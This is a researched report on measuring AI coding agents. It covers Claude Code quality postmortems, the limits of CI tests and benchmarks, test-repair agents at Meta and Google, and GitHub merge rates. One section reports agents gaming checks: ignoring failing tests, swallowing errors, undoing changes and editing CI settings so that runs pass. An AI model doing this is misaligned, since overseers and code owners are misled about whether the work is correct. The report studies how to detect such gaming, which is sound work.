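| March 4 to 25 | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| March 26 to April 6 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| April 7 to 9 | 79% | 80% | 70% |
| April 10 to 15 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| April 16 to 19 | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The average is 79% in three of these periods, each for a different reason. A user in the third column notices nothing until mid-April, while one in the last column sees a 12-point drop in late March. If they discussed it online, each would think the other was exaggerating. Many comments in the Hacker News discussion that Cherny joined show a similar disagreement. Developers who split their work into small, closely reviewed steps reported no decline, while others called the tool useless.

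### Complaints as evidence

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Users regularly suspect that a model has gotten worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, although OpenAI denied making significant changes.

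Users can also imagine an improvement. In a January 2026 Hacker News thread, the developer of another AI product describes announcing changes before they had gone live. Users immediately wrote in to praise the return of the missing quality. The developer also points out that the "same task" may have become harder because the codebase has grown by a month's work. But the developer had sometimes made the product worse by accident, and found it very hard to tell the real complaints from the others.

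The most detailed complaint about Claude Code came on April 2 from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to read less code before editing and to stop too early more often. These symptoms fit the faults Anthropic later confirmed, but Laurenzo's explanation was less reliable. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning from users, and Cherny replied that the update affected only the display.

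Laurenzo also dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Cherny acknowledged that on February 9 Anthropic had begun letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason. The postmortem doesn't list this as a fault. But when a user sent in five problem sessions, Cherny read the transcripts and found that Claude had written no reasoning in the turns where it made up details such as a version number. The logs showed high effort on every request, so the default effort setting wasn't the cause.

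The timing of complaints can also mislead. Some of the most widely shared complaints appeared between April 11 and 14. By Anthropic's account, it had fixed the first two faults by then and had not yet introduced the third. News of a problem takes time to spread, so a daily count of complaints would have pointed to the wrong dates.

Public benchmarks did not settle the argument. On April 12 the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy on the company's test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft disputed the comparison because the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%.

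Another tracker, MarginLab, runs Claude Code on benchmark tasks every day, and a user remarked in early April that it showed no problem. In January, a co-author of SWE-bench had observed that it seemed to use 50 tasks, once a day. If the agent solves about half of them, chance alone moves the daily score by up to

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.14

or 14 percentage points in either direction, which was also the threshold the site displayed. The co-author recommended 300 tasks, run at least five times a day. That would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points, barely enough to notice a 3-point drop. No number of tasks would reveal the caching bug if the agent never paused for an hour.

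### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had faced the same difficulties eight months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults on the servers that run its models.

The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5, so even if every misrouted request had failed, the average would have fallen by less than a percentage point. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic caused many more requests to be misrouted, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server.

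The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes made the model skip the most probable next word. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

As in 2026, the evaluations did not reproduce the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to the traffic change made that day. Privacy rules slowed the search further because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so user feedback gives engineers cases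 they can examine.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its live servers. This addressed the faults of 2025, but the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so a test that sent prompts straight to the model would have passed throughout March and April.

After the second episode, Anthropic changed how it releases Claude Code:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public has.
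- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with tests of individual lines.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable will have a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

Anthropic also improved its automated code reviewer. In a test on the code that had introduced the caching bug, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant repositories, but it did not find it with Opus 4.6.

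Staff use remains a weak check because some of Anthropic's customers work differently from its engineers. Later in 2026, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, apologised for a change to the tool Claude uses to ask users questions. Internal feedback had been good, but users objected, and Shihipar agreed that the change should have been optional and publicly listed.

### A fault that nobody reported

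Logs can reveal problems that users don't notice and benchmarks don't detect. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had trouble finding files. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, from February 2026, explains how the company discovered this by having a language model read thousands of sessions a day from users who share their data. The model follows every step the agent took, looks for the cause of any detour and compares it with patterns from earlier sessions.

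In many sessions the agent searched for Python files with the pattern `*.py`. Some popular search tools apply this pattern to all subfolders, but Kiro's tool does so only with `**/*.py`. The search returned nothing, and the agent concluded that the files didn't exist. It then opened folders one by one or tried other queries, which took about five extra turns per failed search.

The tool had worked as designed and recorded each search as a success, so Cursor's error alerts would not have fired. The agent often finished the task anyway, so it would have received full marks on a benchmark. The user might have noticed that it was slow, but nothing else.

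Kiro added one line to the tool's description. The share of incorrect search patterns then fell from 26.1% to 0.3%, and the share of sessions affected fell from about 23% to less than 0.3%. There was no control group, but the fix almost certainly caused the fall, because it targeted exactly this mistake and the fall was large and came right after it. The benefit to users is less certain. If each affected session had at least one failed search, the fix should save an average of more than one turn per session (0.23 × 5 = 1.15), but Kiro has not published the number of turns before and after.

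The same analysis found that 3.46% of the agent's shell commands tried to change folders in a way that Kiro's tool rejects. These failures affected 18% of sessions, and each used up 2.7 turns on average. This time Kiro changed the tool to correct the command automatically, and the company projects that the failures will almost disappear.

Kiro's sample could also miss problems that arise mainly in large company codebases, because enterprise customers share their sessions only if they opt in.

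### Matching the method to the fault

Each method of detection suits some of these faults and would miss others.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Changes that people notice but nobody measures, such as forgetfulness | Wasted steps in a task that succeeds |
| Logs | Exact events, such as empty searches or the effort level of a request | Poor work that leaves no unusual event |
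| Staged rollout | The effect of one change while others are under way | Faults that are rare or appear only after the rollout |
| Broken-down metrics | A large drop in a small group of sessions | Groups that nobody thought to separate |

The caching bug was probably clearly visible in the logs. Requests that miss the cache are easy to count, and their share should have risen sharply on March 26 in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The rise across all sessions would have been smaller and easier to attribute to heavier use. Anthropic could have inferred from complaints about forgetfulness and allowances running out quickly that the cache-miss rate was the metric to split, and Willison's description of his habits suggests splitting it by how long sessions had been idle.

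A staged rollout gives a change to a small share of users first. If the company chooses them at random, the rollout is also an A/B test, and overlapping changes don't distort the result. A randomized rollout would have suited the word limit, which applied to every session. It would have helped with the effort default only if Anthropic had compared the quality of difficult work as well as waiting times.

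Releasing a change to a small group first does not guarantee that its faults will be caught. Anthropic already did this with server changes in 2025 and still missed the faults. At a rate of 0.8%, a trial with 10,000 requests would contain only about 80 misrouted ones, and Claude would have recovered in some of those. The trial would also have ended long before the traffic change of August 29 made the fault serious.

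User complaints reveal a drop in quality best when someone is watching the agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who runs Claude Code in automated pipelines, where a drop can go unnoticed until several tasks later. By then, the person who finds the error may not know which agent or version did the work. A company can trace such an error only if it records the version, prompt and settings behind every change the agent makes.

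## Passing and broken tests as signs of correct code

When an agent works in an automated pipeline, no user may notice its mistakes. Companies then rely on automatic checks, most commonly whether the project's tests still pass after the agent's change. This check is cheap, takes minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's mood or attention, but it misses some harmful changes and flags some harmless ones.

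### From a change to a failed test

Suppose an agent changes how an online shop calculates discounts and opens a PR. CI first builds the program. If the code doesn't compile, the build fails. Otherwise CI runs the tests, each of which executes some of the code and compares the result with an expected value. One test might check that a €100 order with a 10% discount costs €90. If the agent's version returns €110, the test fails and CI alerts the author.

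*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) explains that CI at Google finds every test in the company's shared codebase that depends on the changed code and runs it before the change is merged. Other failures appear only after merging, for example when two changes work separately but not together. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a bot at Meta that looks for the responsible change by bisection. It tests a version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, then repeats the process on the half that contains the fault. Six test runs are enough to identify the responsible change among 64 candidates.

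A company can count several signals along the way:

| Signal | When it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failed build | Minutes after the change | Misses code that runs but gives wrong results |
| Failed test before merging | Minutes to hours | May be a normal step in the work |
| Broken test after merging | Hours to days | Several changes may be to blame |
| Revert | Hours to months | Misses faults that someone repairs instead |
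| Later bug fix | Days to months | Misses faults that nobody finds |

When a company counts test failures before merging, it should include only those that remain when the agent hands over its work. An agent that runs the tests, sees a failure and fixes its code has done what a good developer would do.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 changes are harmful and the tests catch 60 of them. Suppose also that 5% of the 900 harmless changes fail the tests.

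| | Tests fail | Tests pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless changes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The tests raise 105 alarms, of which 57% are real, and 40 harmful changes go unseen. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

hs / (hs + f(1 − h))

where h is the share of changes that are harmful, s is the share of harmful changes that the tests catch, and f is the share of harmless changes that fail.

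If the company switches to a better agent that makes only 20 harmful changes per 1,000, the same tests catch 12 of them and fail 49 harmless ones. Only about 20% of the 61 failures now come from harmful changes. The number of harmful changes has dropped by 80%, but the failure rate has dropped by only about 42%, from 10.5% to 6.1%, so test failures alone would make the improvement look much smaller than it is.

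Counts of test failures can even rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose another agent makes 150 harmful changes per 1,000, but mostly in code with few tests, so the tests catch only 30% of them. It causes about 88 alarms (45 real and 43 false), compared with 105 alarms in the original example, but leaves 105 harmful changes undetected, compared with 40. Random assignment in an A/B test doesn't prevent this error if one version of the agent tends to put its code where no test runs it.

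### Harmless changes that fail

Some false alarms come from flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same version of the code. A test may depend on a slow network, for example, or on the time of day. Even rare random failures add up. If a change triggers 200 tests and each fails at random once in 4,000 runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 1/4,000)²⁰⁰ = 4.9%

This would be enough to explain the 5% in the example. Google and Meta have agents that repair failing tests, and flaky tests can send these agents looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Google's agent skips tests known to be flaky. Meta runs the test an extra time before its agent starts, to check that the failure is reliable. Running a test again removes most of these false alarms, but it can also hide a real fault that occurs only now and then, such as two processes writing to the same file at once.

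Other harmless changes fail tests because they deliberately change the program's behaviour. If the shop raises its delivery charge from €4 to €5, a test that expects €4 will fail until someone updates it. CI can detect that the behaviour has changed, but not whether anyone intended the change.

Meta's offline benchmark for its repair agent avoided this problem because it included only failures that humans had repaired by changing the program and not the tests. In production, either the program or the test could be wrong, and the agent had no advance information about which. Engineers complained that the agent changed the program, or undid the change that had caused the failure, when it should have updated the test.

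### Harmful changes that pass

A test can't detect a fault in code that it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) ran the test suites of 44 open-source projects on 1,877 merged PRs by five coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python PRs, the tests ran none of the changed lines, so a passing result gave almost no information about the new code. The study didn't compare the agents' PRs with human ones, so the low coverage may be due to the projects and not the agents.

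Error-handling code had the least coverage. Even with the agents' own tests included, more than 80% of its lines went untested in both languages. A fault in this code may stay hidden until, for example, a payment service stops responding.

Agents can fill these gaps by writing tests. About half of the PRs that changed program code also changed tests. Among merged PRs of this kind, the agents' tests raised average coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But only 36% of the Java PRs and 22% of the Python PRs gained any coverage. In most of the Python PRs without a gain, the agent had added tests that ran other code.

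A test can also run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. Many tests use mocks, which are simple stand-ins for other parts of a program. A checkout test with a mock payment service that always returns "paid" will pass even if the real service would reject the request. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

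Some tests would pass whether or not the agent's fix worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make slow code faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Some of these tests may have been meant to check that the program's results stayed the same, which is sensible but doesn't show that it got faster. When the researchers measured how 30 merged fixes changed the code's speed, nine made no significant improvement or made it slower.

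A company can find such tests by running them on the code from before the fix, where they should fail. Lu, Pan and colleagues use this check in a benchmark they built at Cognition (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The check works for bug fixes and new features, but not for changes meant to preserve the program's behaviour.

### Agents that change the tests or the CI settings

An agent that has to make a failing test pass can change the test instead of fixing the code. Ziftci and colleagues found several examples among fixes that Google's repair agent suggested and developers declined. In one, the agent marked the failing test to be ignored and left a note to investigate later. In another, it wrapped the check in code that caught the error and discarded it. It also sometimes undid the developer's change. The tests passed each time, but the problem remained. Google's instructions to the agent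 had not prevented this, so the company is adding a separate step that looks for removed tests and undone changes.

Ziftci and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Dipongkor and colleagues found a small group of Java PRs in which agents had deleted 82 tests and added 31. However, deleting a test is correct if the feature it tests no longer exists. Agents also don't seem especially prone to deleting tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which agent-supported PRs more often added tests, while human PRs more often modified or deleted them.

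An agent can also be right to disable a test. One engineer at Meta thought the repair agent was "being dumb" when it commented out part of a test, then realised that the original change had disabled the function being checked. A company therefore can't assume that every disabled test is cheating, but it can have a person review each one.

An agent can also make a failing run pass by editing the CI settings, for example by removing the step that fails. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026), 2,383 of about 33,600 agent PRs (7%) changed CI configuration files. Automated runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for these PRs and 74.9% for the others. Ghaleb concludes that agents' changes to these files are as reliable as their ordinary code. The success rates can't establish this, because removing a failing check raises the rate just as fixing the code does, and the study didn't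 examine whether any of the changes weakened the checks.

One safeguard is to run the agent's code against the tests and CI settings from before its change. If the old tests fail and the new ones pass, a reviewer can decide whether the behaviour was supposed to change.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

Even when tests are sound, code that passes them may not be acceptable to a project's maintainers. METR found that maintainers accepted far fewer of the agents' changes than had passed the tests. It used existing solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from three Python projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). The solutions came from five models, the oldest being a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024. Maintainers reviewed the solutions that had passed the tests and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR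 counted solutions that had failed the tests as rejected.

Maintainers rejected some solutions for breaking other code or leaving the problem unsolved, and better tests might have caught these. The other main reason for rejection was that working code was too long or ignored the project's conventions, which tests don't normally check.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of solutions that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many more solutions passed the tests and were rejected only for their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The 24-point gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions therefore reflects poor code quality as well as incorrect code.

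The size of the gap also depends on the human baseline of 68%. An agent whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap would be 35 points.

The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted score of the agent with 34% would then range from 62% down to 42%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. But METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being ready, and counted changes rated above 80% as successes. About 85% of the human changes met that threshold, and the agents' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

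The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size varied from 18 points in scikit-learn to 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest, so the evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

The study's design favoured the agents in some ways and the humans in others. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally demand. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which their projects had merged years earlier. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, so they could not revise their code when asked to follow the project's conventions, which is often easy to do.

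Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is the closest follow-up with newer agents. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks and specified in advance the criteria a solution must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any of these criteria scores zero, and the others get a score for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

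In one task, Opus 4.8 had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed the function, only the first line would change. The maintainer's criteria ruled out this approach, but no test of the program's output could have detected it.

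These scores don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks are different and deliberately hard. Cognition also sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the later version gives a zero to agents that looked up a solution online.

### Tests that reject correct code

Benchmark tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

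In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before any test in the file can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task didn't ask for. For example, one original PR fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

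About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

But some models solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Faulty tests lowered the scores and knowledge from training raised them, so either could explain a small difference between two models.

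OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best models had scored 80.3%. If the broken tasks had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have passed some of them. One likely reason is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's automated review found it in 4.1%.

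METR saw much less of this problem. Its maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. METR's sample was small and not random. If the tests rejected a few more valid solutions than the maintainers found, METR's estimate of how many changes maintainers would accept is slightly too low.

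Tests that are too strict do less harm in production than in a benchmark. The agent can't see a benchmark's tests, but on a real project it can usually read the failing test and use the function name that the test calls.

### Test repair at Meta and Google

The repair agents at Meta and Google provide evidence from production about code that passes its tests. Their fixes must pass the tests before an engineer sees them, so the failing test both defines the agent's task and measures its success.

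Meta's agent starts when a test breaks in merged code. It reads the error message, searches the codebase, edits files and runs the tests, usually in about a dozen steps. On 123 past failures, access to test results raised the share it solved in one attempt from 28.5% to 43.9%. In production, a fix also had to pass a language model's quality check and CI before the agent published it.

From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed about 80% of them and merged 405, or 25.5% of all fixes and 31.5% of those reviewed.

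Not all of the other fixes were wrong. Maddila and colleagues classified 100 comments from engineers, and 47 were about tests that were flaky or that someone had already fixed. Another 19 described partly correct fixes as useful, for instance because they pointed to the right file. But 11 were about fixes that ignored how the software was used in production. One of these fixes would have removed a setting that a running program still needed, and the tests had not detected the problem.

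Google's agent works before merging, while the developer is still working on the change. It has run across the company since October 2025:

| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | |
| Agent attempted a repair | 781,874 | 30% |
| Agent found a fix that passed | 421,818 | 54% |
| Agent posted the fix in time | 295,508 | 70% |
| Developer opened the fix | 65,069 | 22% |
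| Developer applied the fix | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied fewer than 10% of the posted fixes, but three experienced engineers judged 67% of the agent's fixes for 195 randomly chosen failures to be correct. Most of the difference is due to developers never opening the fix. Speed matters because the agent took a median of about ten minutes, and half of developers edited their code again within 27 minutes of a failure. Other developers read the fix and typed it in themselves, which the logs don't record as applying it.

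The 67% figure is therefore a better estimate of correctness than the share applied, although the engineers did not own the code and may have misjudged some fixes. It also means about a third of the fixes were wrong or not quite right. In a similar case from production, a test should have required a count of exactly 3, but the agent's version accepted any number above 2, so a program that sent a customer the same bill 50 times would have passed.

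### Later bug fixes and reverts

A later revert or repair may reveal a harmful change that passed every test. Reverts are easy to count, but a team may revert a good change because it was released too early, and developers often repair a small fault without reverting the whole change.

Later bug fixes reveal more of these faults, but linking each fault to the change that caused it is harder. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged PRs in popular open-source projects for 30 days. They first looked for any later bug fix in the same project that edited one of the same files, excluding frequently changed files. By this measure, 22.9% of the agents' PRs needed a fix.

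People and a language model then compared each pair of PRs to see whether the later one corrected the earlier one. Only 4.5% of the agents' PRs had such a fix. A company that counted every bug fix in the same file would have overestimated this share about fivefold.

The researchers also compared agents with humans over the same period. Verified fixes followed 3.7% of the agents' PRs and 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' PRs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. It is fairly clear that fixes followed agents' PRs more often, but the difference could be small.

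This doesn't necessarily mean that agents make more mistakes. They may get different tasks, and people who use agents may also repair more of the faults they find because repairs take them little effort. The agent that wrote the original PR opened 70% of the fixes. The comparison also leaves out unmerged changes, and *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists failing tests and incomplete fixes among the common reasons changes aren't merged.

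### Regressions over months of maintenance

Most of these measures judge one change at a time, but an agent that maintains a project for months has many chances to break something. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this longer work with 100 tasks, each covering the history between two versions of a real project, on average 233 days apart. One agent compares the current code with the later version's tests and writes up to five requirements. Another agent implements them, the tests run, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

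Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. A small risk in each round can produce such results. If an agent has an independent 7% chance of causing a regression in each round, its chance of completing 20 rounds without one is 0.93²⁰, or 23%. At 3% per round, it is 54%.

The measure is strict because it counts a regression even if the agent repairs it in the next round. Newer models from the same company always scored higher overall than older ones, so agents released since March 2026 probably do better.

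*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) had agents carry out three maintenance tasks in a row, each starting from the code left by the previous one. At most 24% of these chains still met all the requirements after the third task. Tests for the current task missed much of the damage because it was to features from earlier tasks. But the study hid the earlier tests from the agents, so they couldn't see what they had broken. In a project with good CI, they would have seen those tests fail and could have fixed the code immediately.

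Where the earlier tests still passed, agents' code was as good a starting point for the next task as the developers' own. This suggests that a team should focus on keeping old tests running and worry less about the style of agents' code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) instead concludes from pairs of dependent tasks that agents' code takes more work to maintain, that this extra work grows as others build on the code, and that current benchmarks miss it. Both findings could be right if much of the extra work comes from behaviour that an agent has already broken without any test failing.

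## Merge rates of agents' pull requests on GitHub

METR asked maintainers to judge agents' code for an experiment, but maintainers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, decide every day whether to merge PRs that agents wrote. Researchers have used the public records of these decisions to calculate each agent's merge rate. A merge shows that somebody accepted the change, which test results alone can't show. But the published rates for a single agent differ by 25 percentage points or more, and different studies rank different agents first.

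### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset that most of this research uses. The dataset contains 932,791 pull requests (PRs) by five agents, from 116,211 projects, and ends on August 1, 2025. Most studies use a smaller part with fuller records: 33,596 PRs from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of these PRs, GitHub Copilot's agent 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459. A language model sorted them by task, such as new features, bug fixes or documentation.

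A PR doesn't always show who wrote it. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the clues used to identify agents' PRs. Devin opens PRs from its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches (separate lines of development) whose names start with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`. Claude Code works under the developer's account, so the researchers looked for the "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line that the agent adds to its work.

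If a developer deletes the line that identifies the agent, the PR looks human. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that at least 5% of the PRs labelled human in AIDev mention an agent's help in their text. AIDev therefore misses an unknown number of agents' PRs, probably including many by Claude Code, and its human group includes some PRs made with agents' help.

Nearly all the PRs date from the spring and summer of 2025, so they reflect the models of that time. Researchers still use them; *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026), for example, takes its sample from AIDev.

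### Four comparisons of the same five agents

Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, calculated a merge rate for each agent on each type of task and averaged each agent's rates. Codex had the highest average, 0.83, and Copilot the lowest, 0.45. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* covers only the 8,106 bug fixes, of which maintainers merged 65.0%.

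In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), Pinna, Gong and colleagues kept 7,156 closed PRs that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) analyzes 9,428 closed PRs from Python projects, collected up to November 2025, and ranks Claude Code first.

| PRs counted | Codex | Copilot | Devin | Cursor | Claude Code |
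|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,549 PRs, average over task types | 83% | 45% | 55% | 67% | 66% |
| 8,106 bug fixes | 81.6% | 42.4% | 42.9% | 68.4% | 57.4% |
| 7,156 closed PRs with a review or comment | 77.9% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 74.5% | 71.9% |
| 9,428 closed PRs in Python projects, adjusted for the project | 73.5% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 63.9% | 84.3% |

Some of the differences come from how the researchers averaged the rates. The averages in the first row give every type of task the same weight, so Claude Code's eight changes to build settings count as much as its 250 new features. If every PR counts equally, Claude Code's merge rate falls from 66% to about 59%, and Cursor's from 67% to about 65%.

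PRs that are still open also affect the merge rate. Copilot and Devin have almost the same merge rate for the bug fixes, but 21.8% of Copilot's fixes were still waiting for a decision, compared with 3.0% of Devin's. Maintainers had merged 54% of the Copilot fixes they had decided on and 44% of the Devin fixes.

Merge rates also depend on the period measured. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, most of them before Copilot's agent and Codex appeared in their data. Devin's overall rate was 61.6% in the full data, but 68.0%, level with Copilot's, in the 11 weeks that all five agents had in common.

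### Task mix

An agent that mostly writes documentation has an easier job than one that mostly builds features. Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers merged 82.1% of documentation PRs and 66.1% of feature PRs. The mix of tasks also differs between agents. Features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's PRs, while Copilot's largest group was bug fixes, at 41.6%.

This can put the better agent behind. Suppose two agents, X and Y, each open 100 PRs:

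| | X: opened | X: merged | Y: opened | Y: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Features | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Total | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 67 (67%) |

Y has a higher merge rate on both kinds of task, but its overall merge rate is 15 points lower because most of its PRs are features. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It is fairer to compare the agents on the same mix of tasks. If half of each agent's PRs were documentation and half were features, X's overall rate would be 70% and Y's would be 77.5%.

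The real data in the study by Pinna and colleagues contain a milder case. Maintainers merged 61.6% of Devin's PRs overall and 77.9% of Codex's, but among PRs that added or changed tests, they merged 64.7% of Devin's and only 59.6% of Codex's. Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons between pairs of agents within each type of task. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found significant differences in only six, five of them for bug fixes.

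Task mix doesn't explain the largest gap in the table, though, which is between Codex and Copilot. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, Codex has a higher merge rate than Copilot for every type of task. Copilot's overall rate is 43%, and it would still be about 43% if Copilot had received the same mix of tasks as Codex. But the categories are broad, since "feature" covers both a new button and a new payment system, so Copilot may still have had harder work within each one.

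### When a tool opens a pull request

When a developer assigns an issue (a reported bug or a request) to Copilot, it opens a draft pull request (PR) before it starts work, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*. If the attempt fails, the draft still counts as an unmerged PR. Codex opens a PR only after the user has approved the work, according to LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard that tracks agents' PRs across GitHub. Most of its failures therefore never become PRs. For this reason, LogicStar warns readers not to treat merge rates as a measure of an agent's quality.

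Suppose two tools use the same model, and each attempts 100 tasks and solves 60. The first opens a pull request for every task, and maintainers merge the 60 good ones. The second shows each result to the user first, and the user throws away 35 of the 40 bad ones. It then opens 65 pull requests, and maintainers merge the 60 good ones. The first tool's merge rate is 60% and the second's is 92%, although the agents did equally good work.

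The published figures fit this explanation. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports merge rates of 82.6% for Codex and 43.0% for Copilot across all 33,596 PRs. When Pinna and colleagues excluded open PRs and those without a comment from a second person, which should remove many abandoned drafts, the gap shrank from 40 points to 10. However, their filters kept 44% of Copilot's PRs and only 9% of Codex's. The Codex PRs that remained may have been the doubtful ones, so the true gap could be larger than 10 points.

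### Merged pull requests per conversation

A merge rate excludes tasks that never led to a PR. Figures Cursor published for June 2026 show how much this can matter. They compare conversations with its cloud agents, which run on Cursor's servers, by number of turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's response).

| | One turn | 12 turns or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that open a PR | About a third | More than four in five |
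| Share of those PRs merged | 67% | 59% |
| Merged PRs per 100 conversations (calculated) | About 22 | At least 47 |

The merge rate is 8 points lower for the long conversations, but they produce about twice as many merged PRs.

This doesn't prove that continuing a conversation with the agent improves the result. Some people only want an answer about their code, which takes one turn and needs no PR. Others probably give up after one bad response and continue only when the agent is making progress. Long conversations also take more of the user's time. Even if nine in ten end in a merge, they yield at most about 8 merged PRs per 100 turns, compared with 22 for short ones.

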